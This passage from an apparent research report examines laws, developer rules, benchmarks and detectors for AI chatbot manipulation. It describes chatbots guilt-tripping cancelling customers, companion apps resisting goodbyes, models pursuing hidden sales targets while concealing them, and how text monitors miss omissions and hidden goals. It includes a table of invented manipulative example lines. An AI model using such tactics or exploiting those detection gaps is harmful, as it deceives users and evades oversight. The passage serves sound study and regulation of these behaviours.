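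The case probably fails on harm, so the company could meet every other element of the ban and still fall outside it. Under the guidelines, harm can be financial, physical or psychological, and its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, whether it can be undone, how it accumulates, how widely it spreads and how vulnerable the person is. This customer has lost €180 and had an unpleasant evening. If 50,000 people stayed for a year because of the same remark, the company would collect €9 million, but that total may not be enough, because according to the Future of Privacy Forum the effect on each individual must still be material and significant.

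If the customer were recovering from an eating disorder and the chatbot shamed her into training every day, the likely harm would be physical as well as psychological, and much more serious. The ban might then apply even if the chatbot used the same words.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, whatever technique is used. The ban again applies only where the exploitation materially distorts behaviour and significant harm is at least reasonably likely. The guidelines' examples include an AI toy that keeps a child playing by setting increasingly risky challenges, and a therapy chatbot that steers people with cognitive disabilities towards expensive medical products. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a briefing by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, reports an example close to conditioning,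 in which a system exploits people through reinforcement schedules (the timing of rewards). Loneliness and grief are not on the Act's list of vulnerabilities, though Article 5(1)(a) can still apply to a technique that exploits them.

Both provisions allow a good deal of persuasion. An AI system may appeal to people's emotions if it does so openly and with accurate information. A music service may detect a listener's mood and choose songs to suit it, as long as it avoids playing too much depressing music. Arthur Cox also reports that the Commission thinks an engaging companion app is unlikely to cause significant harm if it does not manipulate users.

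### The code of practice, and enforcement so far

The AI Act has separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which underlie many different products. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign as a way to show compliance. Signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It singles out long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

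Signatories therefore have to judge whether their model makes such campaigns easier and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This part of the code would clearly cover a model that could talk thousands of voters out of voting, with a different argument for each, but a chatbot that shames subscribers is too small a matter for it.

National authorities enforce Article 5, but no fine for manipulation under it has been widely reported. The known cases against chatbots rely on older laws. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion app, €5 million in 2025 for breaching data protection law. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They claim that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News.

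### Laws that name the tactics

American states have gone around the problem of measuring harm by listing what a chatbot may not do. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), an operator that knows a user is under 18, or aims its companion chatbot at minors, must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques". These are techniques that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The bill names eight:

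- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partner or building a romantic bond
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete the account
- output designed to isolate the user from family and friends, or to make the chatbot the user's only emotional support
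- encouraging minors to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- statements designed to discourage breaks or to suggest that the minor needs to return often
- asking for gifts, purchases or other spending as necessary to keep the relationship going

Of these, simulated distress at a goodbye is the closest to conditioning, because it penalizes one particular thing the user does. Read literally, this item covers a chatbot that claims to be hurt, but not one that makes the user ashamed. It might therefore not cover the fitness chatbot's remark about the children, or the free week the chatbot offers whenever its user backs out of cancelling. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could still apply the general phrase to both.

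The bill exempts customer service bots, but a bot can lose the exemption if it sustains a relationship over many conversations and tends to stir the user's emotions. A fitness coaching bot that chats with a teenager every day might well do both. A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection law. Oregon's SB 1546, another 2026 companion chatbot law, also adds protections for minors.

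The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers many more systems. It applies to nearly any chatbot that holds an open-ended conversation, with exceptions such as customer service tools that cannot discuss anything else. It defines twelve "unsafe" features. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, has feelings or has a personal relationship with the user. It may not make emotional appeals, flatter the user or ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. It may not encourage secrecy or isolation.

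One of the twelve bars the chatbot from using what a minor has told it about health or personal matters more than twelve hours earlier, or in any previous session. This would remove much of the information a chatbot could use to influence a minor slowly and personally, but also much of what it could use to help, such as knowing that a pupil is dyslexic.

Another concerns output that misleads minors about whether the chatbot is a machine without feelings. The output needs only a "capacity or tendency" to deceive, so nobody has to show that a child believed it. The bill counts "credulous and unthinking minors" among those the output might deceive.

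Operators must check that any user is an adult before giving them access to these features, and a user's own claim to be over 18 is not enough. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the bill, according to the Associated Press. The bill's text sets a start date of 1 January 2027, while Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* reports that it takes effect in six months.

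China's rules on human-like interaction services protect adults as well. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the final text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. Article 8 bans pandering to users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It also bans using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that damage their rights and interests.

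Other articles restrict providers without mentioning damage. Article 10 forbids providers to make psychological control, addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Under Article 19, a provider must stop the service promptly when the user asks to leave, and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user from leaving. Article 18 requires providers to remind users how long they have spent on the service after every two hours of continuous use. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, it also requires a conspicuous notice that the replies come from an AI. Minors may not have virtual partners or family members.

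The fines under China's rules are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) converts the ordinary range to between $1,500 and $15,000, rising to about $30,000 if someone's life or health is harmed. The power to shut down a service that refuses to comply probably matters more to a large provider.

| Rule | Who is protected | What is banned | Must harm be shown? | Takes effect |
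|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Everyone | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour | Yes: significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | People vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation | Exploiting the vulnerability so as to distort behaviour | Yes: the same threshold | 2 February 2025 |
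| Washington HB 2225 | Minors, if the operator knows their age or aims the chatbot at them | Manipulative engagement techniques, with eight examples | No | 1 January 2027 |
| New York S9051-B | Minors, and anyone whose age the operator has not checked | Twelve unsafe features | No | 1 January 2027 |
| China's rules on human-like interaction | All users, with extra rules for minors and older people | Inducing dependence, psychological manipulation, obstructing exit | Article 8 names damage but sets no minimum; Articles 10 and 19 name none | 15 July 2026 |

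### What developers ask of their own models

The developers' rules limit what a model is capable of, how it behaves towards its users, and what people may use it for.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", thresholds beyond which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no further precautions. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result. The company tests for this partly through trials with human participants. A model above the threshold needs stronger safeguards before release. This part of the framework doesn't apply to a model below the threshold, even if it shames subscribers every day.

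The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of dangerous capability, and a high enough rating in any of them could stop a release. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the 2025 version, a model could be far more persuasive than its predecessor without that alone triggering any safeguard.

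OpenAI's behavioural rules for its models are in a public document, the Model Spec. The models should not deceive, manipulate or flatter users. They may write persuasive political material for a general audience, but not material that exploits what they know about a particular person or group. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, but no release test enforced it.

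Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is also mainly about behaviour. It tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, so it would cover the true stories about plane crashes that keep a friend from flying. It also warns against encouraging more engagement or reliance than is in the person's real interest. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, the constitution treats this as a sign that something has gone wrong.

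The constitution also says that companies building products on Claude may give it a persona or restrict it to certain topics, but may not turn it against its users. An instruction to make customers feel guilty about leaving would break that rule. Whether Claude should help a user write a persuasive speech is a separate question that depends on the harm the speech might do and on Anthropic's rules about use.

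These documents cover subtler conduct than the statutes do, and they cover adults. But each company can rewrite its own rules, as OpenAI did with persuasion, and a manipulated customer usually cannot enforce them.

### Does the European threshold miss slow harm?

Krook (2025) argues that the AI Act covers significant harms that accumulate over time, but is unlikely to prevent those that come with prolonged chatbot use. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which the European consumer organisation produced with a law clinic at Sciences Po, draws on tests of Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. It concludes that the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm, and that uncertainty about which practices count as manipulative limits the ban further.

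The guidelines explicitly list psychological harm, and they count duration and cumulative effects towards whether harm is significant. If a user becomes more isolated over a year of daily conversations, the harm could therefore qualify even if no single day did much damage. This would be hard to prove, because someone would have to separate the chatbot's contribution from everything else that happened to the user that year.

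The guidelines offer no similar solution for small losses spread over many people, like the 50,000 subscribers who lose €180 each. Defenders of the threshold can reply that Article 5 was meant to work alongside other laws. EU consumer law requires only a likely effect on the average consumer's decision, not significant harm, and EU data protection law already treats manipulative design as unfair. A ban that carries the Act's heaviest fines should perhaps be hard to trigger, or it would threaten ordinary advertising. This is a fair defence of the law as a whole, but it means anyone monitoring for the fitness company's guilt trip in Europe should look to consumer law before the AI Act.

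### Can a law about intent apply to a machine?

A law that applied only to manipulation planned by a person would not cover manipulation that training produces by accident. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act avoids most of this problem by covering techniques that have a prohibited effect, even without a prohibited objective. However, it also uses the words "purposefully manipulative", so whether it requires intent is still open to dispute.

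The guidelines replace intent with a standard closer to negligence. A provider may escape the ban if the manipulation was incidental and the provider took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it. The fitness company could make that case in the first month, but its case would be much weaker once it had seen in its own logs that guilt trips kept customers paying. Once a company's monitoring has found manipulation, the company can no longer easily call it an accident. The rule would work badly if companies could protect themselves by not looking, which is one reason to require monitoring as well.

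The exemption for hallucinations leaves a gap in the case of the invented fee. A company that has warned its users about errors could describe any false statement as an error, including one that training reinforced because it kept customers. That excuse is less plausible if the mistakes consistently favour the company, since random mistakes about fees should sometimes favour the customer.

Washington's list also depends partly on intent, since three of its eight techniques use the word "designed". Excessive praise counts if it is designed to foster attachment or prolong use. If the praise resulted from training on thumbs-up ratings, the operator can argue that nobody designed it for that purpose. An enforcer could reply that choosing the ratings as a training target was the design decision, but the bill does not settle the point.

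### Is "manipulative engagement" too vague to obey?

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several categories in New York's law are broad or undefined, which raises the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council of New York State calls the bill's definition of a chatbot overly broad and warns that the bill would in effect bar minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

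The law bans flattery without defining it, so it is unclear whether a homework chatbot may begin its answer to a fifteen-year-old's question about photosynthesis with "Great question!" Suppose she later writes that she has failed an exam and can't stop crying. If the chatbot asks how she is feeling now, that could count as a direct response to her message, which the law permits, or as an unsolicited question about her emotions, which it bans. A cautious operator might train its chatbot to say nothing about her distress, which would do little to protect her.

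Washington's text is easier to follow because most of its examples describe recognisable events, such as asking for a purchase to maintain the relationship. It also requires only reasonable measures. New York's law covers features that produce the banned output "at any point", so an operator could be liable for a rare failure despite careful precautions. New York's attorney general can write rules to clarify the categories, and a few worked examples of permitted praise and concern would answer much of the objection.

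The Chinese scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) raise similar doubts about their country's rules in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They criticize how the final text defines its concepts and recommend a general definition followed by a list of cases. This would combine the breadth of the European wording with the clarity of Washington's examples.

### Why protect only children?

The woman with the fitness subscription is an adult, so Washington's list of techniques would not protect her, and New York's restrictions would cover her only until the company had checked her age. Yet feigned abandonment and pressure to stay can work on adults too. China's rules identify vulnerable groups by a single criterion, and the Chinese scholars propose that the law should also consider a person's mental condition.

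Supporters of narrower laws can answer that adults are entitled to choose companions that legislators find distasteful. Some adults want a chatbot that plays a romantic partner, and a general ban on "mimicking romantic partnership" would deny them one. General consumer protection law still covers adults, and the eight states' suit against OpenAI relies partly on it. Washington also requires reminders that the chatbot is not human and a protocol for suicidal users, regardless of age.

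The argument that adults should be free to choose is much stronger for some techniques than for others. An adult may want a simulated romance, but few would choose a system that acts heartbroken whenever they try to delete the account. Extending the rule against this one technique to adults would restrict their freedom very little. China's rule against obstructing users who try to leave already comes close to this, and it requires no judgement about which relationships are good for people.

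### What a detector would have to show

Most of New York's twelve features can appear in a single reply. A monitor that reads text could flag a claim to have feelings or a request for secrecy, and the operator would need to add only the user's age. Checking the limit on old personal information requires tracing where a detail came from and when the user supplied it. Checking Washington's ban on simulated distress requires the user's preceding message, because the tactic counts only as a response to someone who wants to leave or cut down. Transcripts may not be enough where the bill uses the word "designed", and an investigator would want the company's instructions and the measures it trained the model on.

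Checking for breaches of China's ban on induced dependence requires records of months of use and evidence about the user's life outside the app. The provider may not have that outside evidence and perhaps should not collect it. China also bans making addiction a goal of the service. The best evidence of such a goal would be product targets and training rewards, interpreted using the incentive diagrams described earlier. A reward for hours of use would not prove that the provider had a forbidden goal, but it would be an obvious starting point for an investigation.

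A breach of Article 5(1)(a) takes the most steps to prove. A text monitor can show that the technique was used. Proving distortion requires comparing how many customers stayed after receiving the guilt trip with how many similar customers stayed without it. Proving harm requires following what happened to those who stayed, or showing that serious harm was reasonably likely. Article 5(1)(b) also requires evidence of the person's age, disability or finances, which is sensitive data for any monitor to hold.

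Testers must gather evidence for DeepMind's threshold and the European code of practice before a model is released. Both concern what the model could do to people if it were used to manipulate them, so testers have to instruct it to try, because ordinary transcripts of a well-behaved model reveal little. The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution call for a test of how often the model manipulates people when nobody has asked it to. A company that publishes both kinds of rule needs both tests, because a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

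## How is manipulation recognised in what a system says?

To count manipulation in a chatbot's replies, researchers first turn a definition into a coding scheme, which is a list of labels described closely enough that two people reading the same reply would usually choose the same ones. If manipulation is defined as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, the labels name tactics that tend to do this, such as a false deadline or an appeal to guilt, because readers can't see the person's reasoning in a transcript. A detector built on the scheme finds those tactics, including some that are harmless in context.

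### A catalogue of cues

El-Sayed and colleagues compiled a catalogue of such tactics from the research literature and from workshops with philosophers, linguists, neuroscientists and economists. They group the cues under six mechanisms. The table lists the main cues that can appear in text, starting with the mechanisms they rank as most likely to damage a person's decision-making. The examples are invented lines for the fitness chatbot.

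| Mechanism | Cue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Misrepresented identity | "I lost 20 kilos on this plan myself." |
| | False authority | "Speaking as a sports physician, stopping now is risky." |
| Manipulative strategies | Social conformity pressure | "Hardly anyone your age gives up at this point." |
| | Stirring up negative emotions | "Imagine how ashamed you'll be in January." |
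| | Gaslighting | "You never asked to cancel. You must be tired." |
| | Othering | "Quitters aren't like you and me." |
| | Scapegoating | "Your husband is the reason you stopped training." |
| | Threats | "If you cancel, I won't answer any more questions." |
| | Unfounded promises | "Stay three months and you'll never gain weight again." |
| Anthropomorphism | Simulated feelings | "I was so proud when you finished that run." |
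| Trust and rapport | Flattery | "You're the most disciplined person I coach." |
| | Sycophancy | "You're right, warming up is a waste of time." |
| | Claims of a relationship | "We're a team, you and I." |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring | "A personal trainer costs £90 an hour. We cost £12 a month." |
| | Defaults | "I'll renew you for a year unless you object." |
| | Framing as a loss | "Cancelling throws away eleven months of progress." |
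| | Cherry-picking | "Members who stay lose four kilos." (So do members who leave.) |
| Personalisation | Use of remembered details | "In March you told me about your father's heart attack." |
| | Adapting to mood | "You sound low, so let's decide this quickly." |

A reply can contain several of these cues without being manipulative. The full catalogue even includes politeness, because it helps a system establish rapport. Personalisation ranks last because an honest argument often has to fit the person, such as when suggesting a break to someone with a history of burnout. The catalogue describes how text persuades, so anyone who turns it into a detector must decide which cues count by themselves and which count only in certain circumstances. For example, mentioning the father's heart attack should count if the customer is trying to cancel, but not if she has reported chest pain.

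### How a reply gets its labels

*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) takes seven labels for manipulation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject. Three of them could apply to the fitness chatbot's reply. Guilt-tripping makes the target feel guilty for not wanting to comply. Negging makes her feel bad about herself and implies that refusing would prove she is right to feel that way. Peer pressure suggests that friends or peers will think less of her if she refuses. The chatbot's line about the user giving up on herself again looks like negging, while the line about her children could be guilt-tripping, peer pressure or both.

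Contro and colleagues' annotators read each conversation and rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that each tactic was present and, more generally, that the AI was being manipulative. The researchers averaged the ratings for each conversation and counted a tactic as present if its average was at least 4. With a cut-off of 5, they would have counted fewer tactics as present.

A *model judge* is a language model prompted to label another model's replies. It receives the conversation, the definition of each label and an instruction to answer yes or no for each one. The other common method is to train a classifier on labelled examples. El-Sayed and colleagues report that training on 100 to 10,000 examples has tended to work better than prompting with few or no examples, and that determined people have got harmful text past prompted classifiers. Both methods need human labels,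 either to train the detector or to check it.

### How far do two readers agree?

Suppose two annotators, Ada and Ben, each read the same 100 replies and mark the manipulative ones.

| | Ben flags | Ben clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada flags** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Ada clears** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 of the 100 replies, so their raw agreement is 0.85. If they flagged replies at random at the same rates, both would flag a reply with probability 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 and both would clear it with probability 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so chance agreement is 0.65. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieve. Here it is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

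Suppose a judge learns to copy Ada perfectly, and the developer tests it against Ben's labels. The judge flags 20 replies, and Ben flagged 15 of them. Its *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 75%. Its *recall*, the share of true cases that it flags, is 15 out of the 25 that Ben flagged, or 60%. The judge has made no mistakes by Ada's standard, even though these scores look like those of a mediocre detector. More training on Ada's labels can't improve its score against Ben's.

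The developer would do better to keep the 15 disputed replies, ask more people to label them, and report the detector's results on them separately. Discarding them would leave perfect agreement on the rest, but the judge would then never be trained or tested on the borderline cases. The therapy chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned harmful behaviour from replies of that kind after a judge had removed the openly harmful ones.

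Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrow. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. Two raters looked for six tactics, such as suggesting that the user is leaving too soon. Across the apps, their agreement ranged from 0.91 to 1 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Among replies they agreed on, 374 of 1,000 from five apps were manipulative, and none from a sixth app, Flourish. The raters knew which moment to look at and what the user wanted then, so they had little to interpret.

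### Six patterns in single replies

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for "dark patterns", a term from web design for layouts that steer people against their own intentions. The researchers wrote sample messages meant to provoke each pattern, then had language models generate similar ones, which they checked. Each model answered each of the 660 messages once, giving 9,240 replies. Three language models labelled every reply, and three people labelled 1,680 of them as a check.

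The six categories only loosely match manipulation. "Brand bias" means favouring the developer's own products, and "sneaking" means changing the meaning of a text when asked to rephrase or summarise it. "Harmful generation" includes outputs such as an essay praising starvation diets, which may endanger the user without manipulating anyone.

Only one of the judges produced the often-quoted result that dark patterns appeared in 48% of replies. The table shows how often each judge found each pattern and, in brackets, its kappa with the human annotators.

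| Category | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| User retention | 49% (0.62) | 73% (0.72) | 77% (0.66) |
| Brand bias | 15% (0.49) | 19% (0.49) | 29% (0.44) |
| Sycophancy | 4% (0.57) | 8% (0.27) | 13% (0.73) |
| Anthropomorphism | 18% (0.75) | 40% (0.64) | 35% (0.69) |
| Harmful generation | 56% (0.98) | 50% (0.90) | 55% (0.96) |
| Sneaking | 49% (0.56) | 66% (0.46) | 79% (0.42) |
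| All categories | 32% (0.75) | 43% (0.70) | 48% (0.71) |

The overall kappas look respectable partly because they include harmful generation, the category least related to manipulation. On sycophancy, the Gemini judge agreed with the human annotators 89% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.27. Sycophancy was rare, so two raters who marked nearly every reply as not sycophantic would agree on most replies by chance. A developer who reported only the 89% would hide how weak the agreement was beyond chance.

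Comparisons between models varied less from judge to judge than the absolute rates did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate under all three judges, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest or joint highest. Kran and colleagues found signs that the Gemini judge was lenient towards Google's own models on brand bias, which is a reason not to use a company's model as the only judge of its products. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the messages were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are not estimates of how often current chatbots manipulate people in ordinary use.

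The benchmark would also miss the fitness chatbot's guilt trip, a tactic web designers call confirmshaming. Kran and colleagues left it out because they judged that chatbots rarely do anything like it, though they acknowledge that it may be common in models designed to sell subscriptions. The goodbye messages from companion apps suggest that it is not rare in products that profit from keeping users.

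### Conversations written to order

Contro and colleagues built their dataset to help people develop monitors for chatbots. A single language model wrote both the user's and the chatbot's side of each conversation. The researchers gave it a scenario and an outcome for the chatbot to push, such as buying a faster route through airport security. They also instructed it to use one of the seven tactics, to be persuasive, or simply to be helpful. Seven people then judged 553 of the conversations.

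Annotators found manipulation in 84% of the conversations with an instruction to manipulate, in 75% of those with an instruction only to persuade, and in 10% of the helpful ones. The 75% figure is the most worrying for a company that tells its chatbot to be persuasive and assumes it will stick to arguments. However, the annotators saw gaslighting in 56% of the persuasive conversations, perhaps partly because their definition of gaslighting covers making someone doubt their own judgement and rely more on the speaker's advice. An honest adviser may also do this when a client is wrong.

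The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a conversation was manipulative (an alpha of 0.61) but much less on which tactics it used. Alpha was 0.59 for peer pressure, 0.23 for guilt-tripping and 0.17 for negging. Gwet's AC1, a measure less affected by rare labels, is higher for most tactics, though only 0.36 for guilt-tripping and 0.24 for gaslighting. The general label may be enough for a monitor that passes suspicious chats to a human reviewer, but a regulator enforcing a list of named tactics, like Washington's, needs labels for the specific tactics.

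The researchers then compared large language models, used as judges, with small classifiers that could run on a user's phone without sending private chats elsewhere. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Averaged over all the labels, the best small classifier scored 0.61 and the best large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.62. The gap was wider on the general question of whether a conversation was manipulative, where the large model scored 0.91 and the small classifier 0.81.

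The small classifier's score of 0.81 overstates its ability. Judging by the percentages above and the mix of instructions, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations were manipulative, so a program that flagged every conversation would score at least 0.80. In real traffic, where manipulation is presumably much rarer, false alarms could easily outnumber true cases. The 2025 paper reported that small and large models were comparable and that neither was ready for real oversight. But the abstract of the 2026 workshop version, on Civic and Responsible AI's *AI oversight* page, reports that large models detect manipulation best and that small ones need more work.

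The same research group had more success with a narrower task, distinguishing product recommendations the user had asked for from unsolicited ones. On 630 generated conversations, GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt was right 86% of the time, and a compact classifier was right 79% of the time.

### A hidden target and a wavering user

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in longer exchanges. Its 1,000 scenarios, written mostly with the help of Gemini 3.1 Pro, covered five areas: emotional support, consumer choices, life planning, civic questions and decisions near the edge of the rules. Thirteen models each played the assistant in every scenario for four turns. GPT-4o played the user, and another copy of GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies.

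Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150, where higher is worse, significantly more than the other nine models. These four also rank high for general ability on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences. GPT-5.4 ranks second there but was not among the four, so a capable model does not have to score badly.

It is harder to say what the scores measure. The assistant's instructions gave it a "hidden KPI" (a target to pursue), described the user's weaknesses and told it never to mention the target. One of the most frequent strategies, "tactical deception", means appearing to share the user's goals while pursuing other ones. A model that only followed its instructions would largely fit that description. The scores therefore reflect how far a model will go for a hidden target more than its propensity to manipulate when nobody has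 given it one.

The instructions to the judge also pushed scores upwards. The judge was not to give a zero lightly, and was to count even one extra sentence of empathy if the assistant had planned it as a tactic. It could see such plans because, unlike the simulated user, it had access to the assistant's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

Fourteen people scored 1,680 of the dialogues, with two people scoring each one. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120, while the judge's scores fell mostly between 20 and 40. After adjusting for each person's scoring habits, Yue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.459 between the human scores and the judge's, which they call strong evidence of consistency. It is strong evidence that the two are related, but the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones, which is too little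 to rely on the judge's score for any one conversation.

Two strategies, denying facts and doubling down on an error, never appeared in 13,000 dialogues. Yue and colleagues think safety training has probably suppressed them. The simulated user may also have seldom caught the assistant in an error, and a model can only double down after someone has challenged it.

### What do the detectors get wrong?

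Warmth is easy to mistake for manipulation. In one test message from Kran and colleagues, a user who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to asks for encouraging words. The user retention label covers attempts to foster a sense of friendship, which a kind answer to that message would almost certainly do. Some replies in this category deserve suspicion, such as Llama 3 70B's promise to be "always here" for a user who wanted to talk every day. Claude 3 Opus declined the same request, saying that its role wasn't to form ongoing relationships. GPT-4o nevertheless flagged 84% of Opus's replies in the category, which suggests that the label is also being applied to ordinary friendliness.

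Role-play causes a similar error. If a user asks a chatbot to play a grumpy sea captain in a story, its lines suggest that it is something other than a chatbot, which fits the benchmark's definition of anthropomorphism. Nobody is misled, but a judge given only one reply, without the user's request, can't detect that.

Honest warnings resemble fear tactics because both draw attention to something bad that may happen. When Gemini 2.5 Pro checked Contro and colleagues' conversations for "fear enhancement", it found 91% of the cases the annotators had marked, but more than half of its flags were on conversations they had not marked. Contro and colleagues do not report how many of these contained fair warnings. A monitor that made such errors could still harm patients if the developer of a medical chatbot responded to its flags by training the chatbot to sound less alarmed about chest pain.

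Careful wording can also be mistaken for manipulation. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence fell, but its scores for vagueness and feigned neutrality rose. They suggest the model may just have been wording its answers more carefully.

Detectors also miss some manipulation, especially when it works by leaving things out. Suppose the fitness company offers a free plan that would suit the customer, but the chatbot compares only the monthly and yearly prices. Every sentence is true and polite. El-Sayed and colleagues list this as cherry-picking, but a judge can recognise it only if it is given the facts that a fair answer would include. Those facts could be a one-page list of plans and terms for a subscription, but nobody could write a complete list for advice on whether to change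 careers.

Evasive language is hard to spot, even in written text. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reports tests of language models on MentalManip, a collection of film dialogue. Across four prompting methods, the models recognised at most 14% of the cases of evasion, 10% of denial and 4% of feigned innocence. The dialogue is from films rather than chatbots, but tactics like these leave fewer verbal traces than threats do, whether a person or a chatbot uses them.

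A hidden goal may leave no trace in a single reply. A neutral adviser and a chatbot instructed to sell yearly plans could both say "The yearly plan works out cheaper." Yue and colleagues' judge avoided this problem by reading the assistant's reasoning, but an outside auditor usually has only the replies. Comparing many conversations can help. If the chatbot recommends the yearly plan even to people who say they are moving abroad next month, that is evidence of a hidden goal.

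What counts as pressure also varies between cultures. "Think of what your parents gave up for your education" may be a normal part of a career discussion in one family and a guilt trip in another. Yue and colleagues wrote their scenarios in Chinese, machine-translated them into English, and had two bilingual experts check a tenth of them for meaning. A translation can keep a line's meaning and still change how pushy it sounds. Contro and colleagues accepted only annotators who matched every tactic to its definition in a screening test. This makes the labels more consistent, but seven people who learned the same definitions can't show how differently other readers would interpret the same words. A company with users in many countries would need annotators from each of them, and should report consistent differences between countries as a finding instead of averaging them out.

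### Should a model play the user?

The case for simulated users rests on cost and ethics, as it did in Williams and colleagues' training experiments. Simulation let Yue and colleagues give all 13 models the same user profiles and dilemmas, which would be very hard to arrange with people. Their scenarios also include emotional coercion and the exploitation of psychological weaknesses, which no ethics board should let researchers try on a lonely person.

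The objection to simulated users is that they follow their instructions. Yue and colleagues instructed GPT-4o, which played the user, to waver 30–60% of the time when the assistant hit one of the user's weaknesses. They report that the user's resistance fell as manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of −0.89. But the wavering was built in, and one judge scored both manipulation and resistance, so the correlation is weak evidence of how people respond.

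When one model writes both sides of a conversation, the simulated user can end up cooperating with the manipulation. In a sample conversation from Contro and colleagues, the chatbot uses negging to sell premium meeting software, and the user replies, "I do want to be seen as an effective leader…", as the tactic requires. The model was also instructed to rate how well the finished conversation represented the tactic, which would encourage textbook examples. A classifier trained on these may perform poorly on real conversations in which the customer changes the subject, swears or stops replying.

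A simulated customer is good enough for testing whether a model will write a guilt trip when a customer tries to leave, provided that people check a sample of the labels and some of the test messages come from real chats. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend automated tests as the main method, with human trials to check that the results reflect real human judgement. Testing whether the guilt trip would make anyone stay requires human participants.

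## How is its effect on people measured?

Researchers ask people what they think, let them talk to a chatbot that has been given a goal, and ask them again. A change in their answers is only weak evidence that the chatbot influenced them, because people often answer the same question differently the second time. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that does something else between the two rounds of questions, and what that group does determines what the experiment can show.

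The Gemini 3 Pro study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind consisted of nine such experiments, covering public policy, investment and health in each of three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were British, 3,749 American and 2,762 Indian.

### What the participants did

Each participant first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy trials, they might rate their support for police use of live facial recognition. In the investment trials, they split a hypothetical sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health trials, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves 30% of users groggy the next morning, and a gentler one that takes over an hour to work.

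The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions and chose which side the material would favour. Some people read flip cards with short arguments for that side. Others chatted with Gemini, instructed to argue for that side. The rest chatted with Gemini instructed to argue for that side and use manipulative cues. Akbulut and colleagues call the two chatbot conditions "non-explicit steering" (goal only) and "explicit steering" (told to manipulate).

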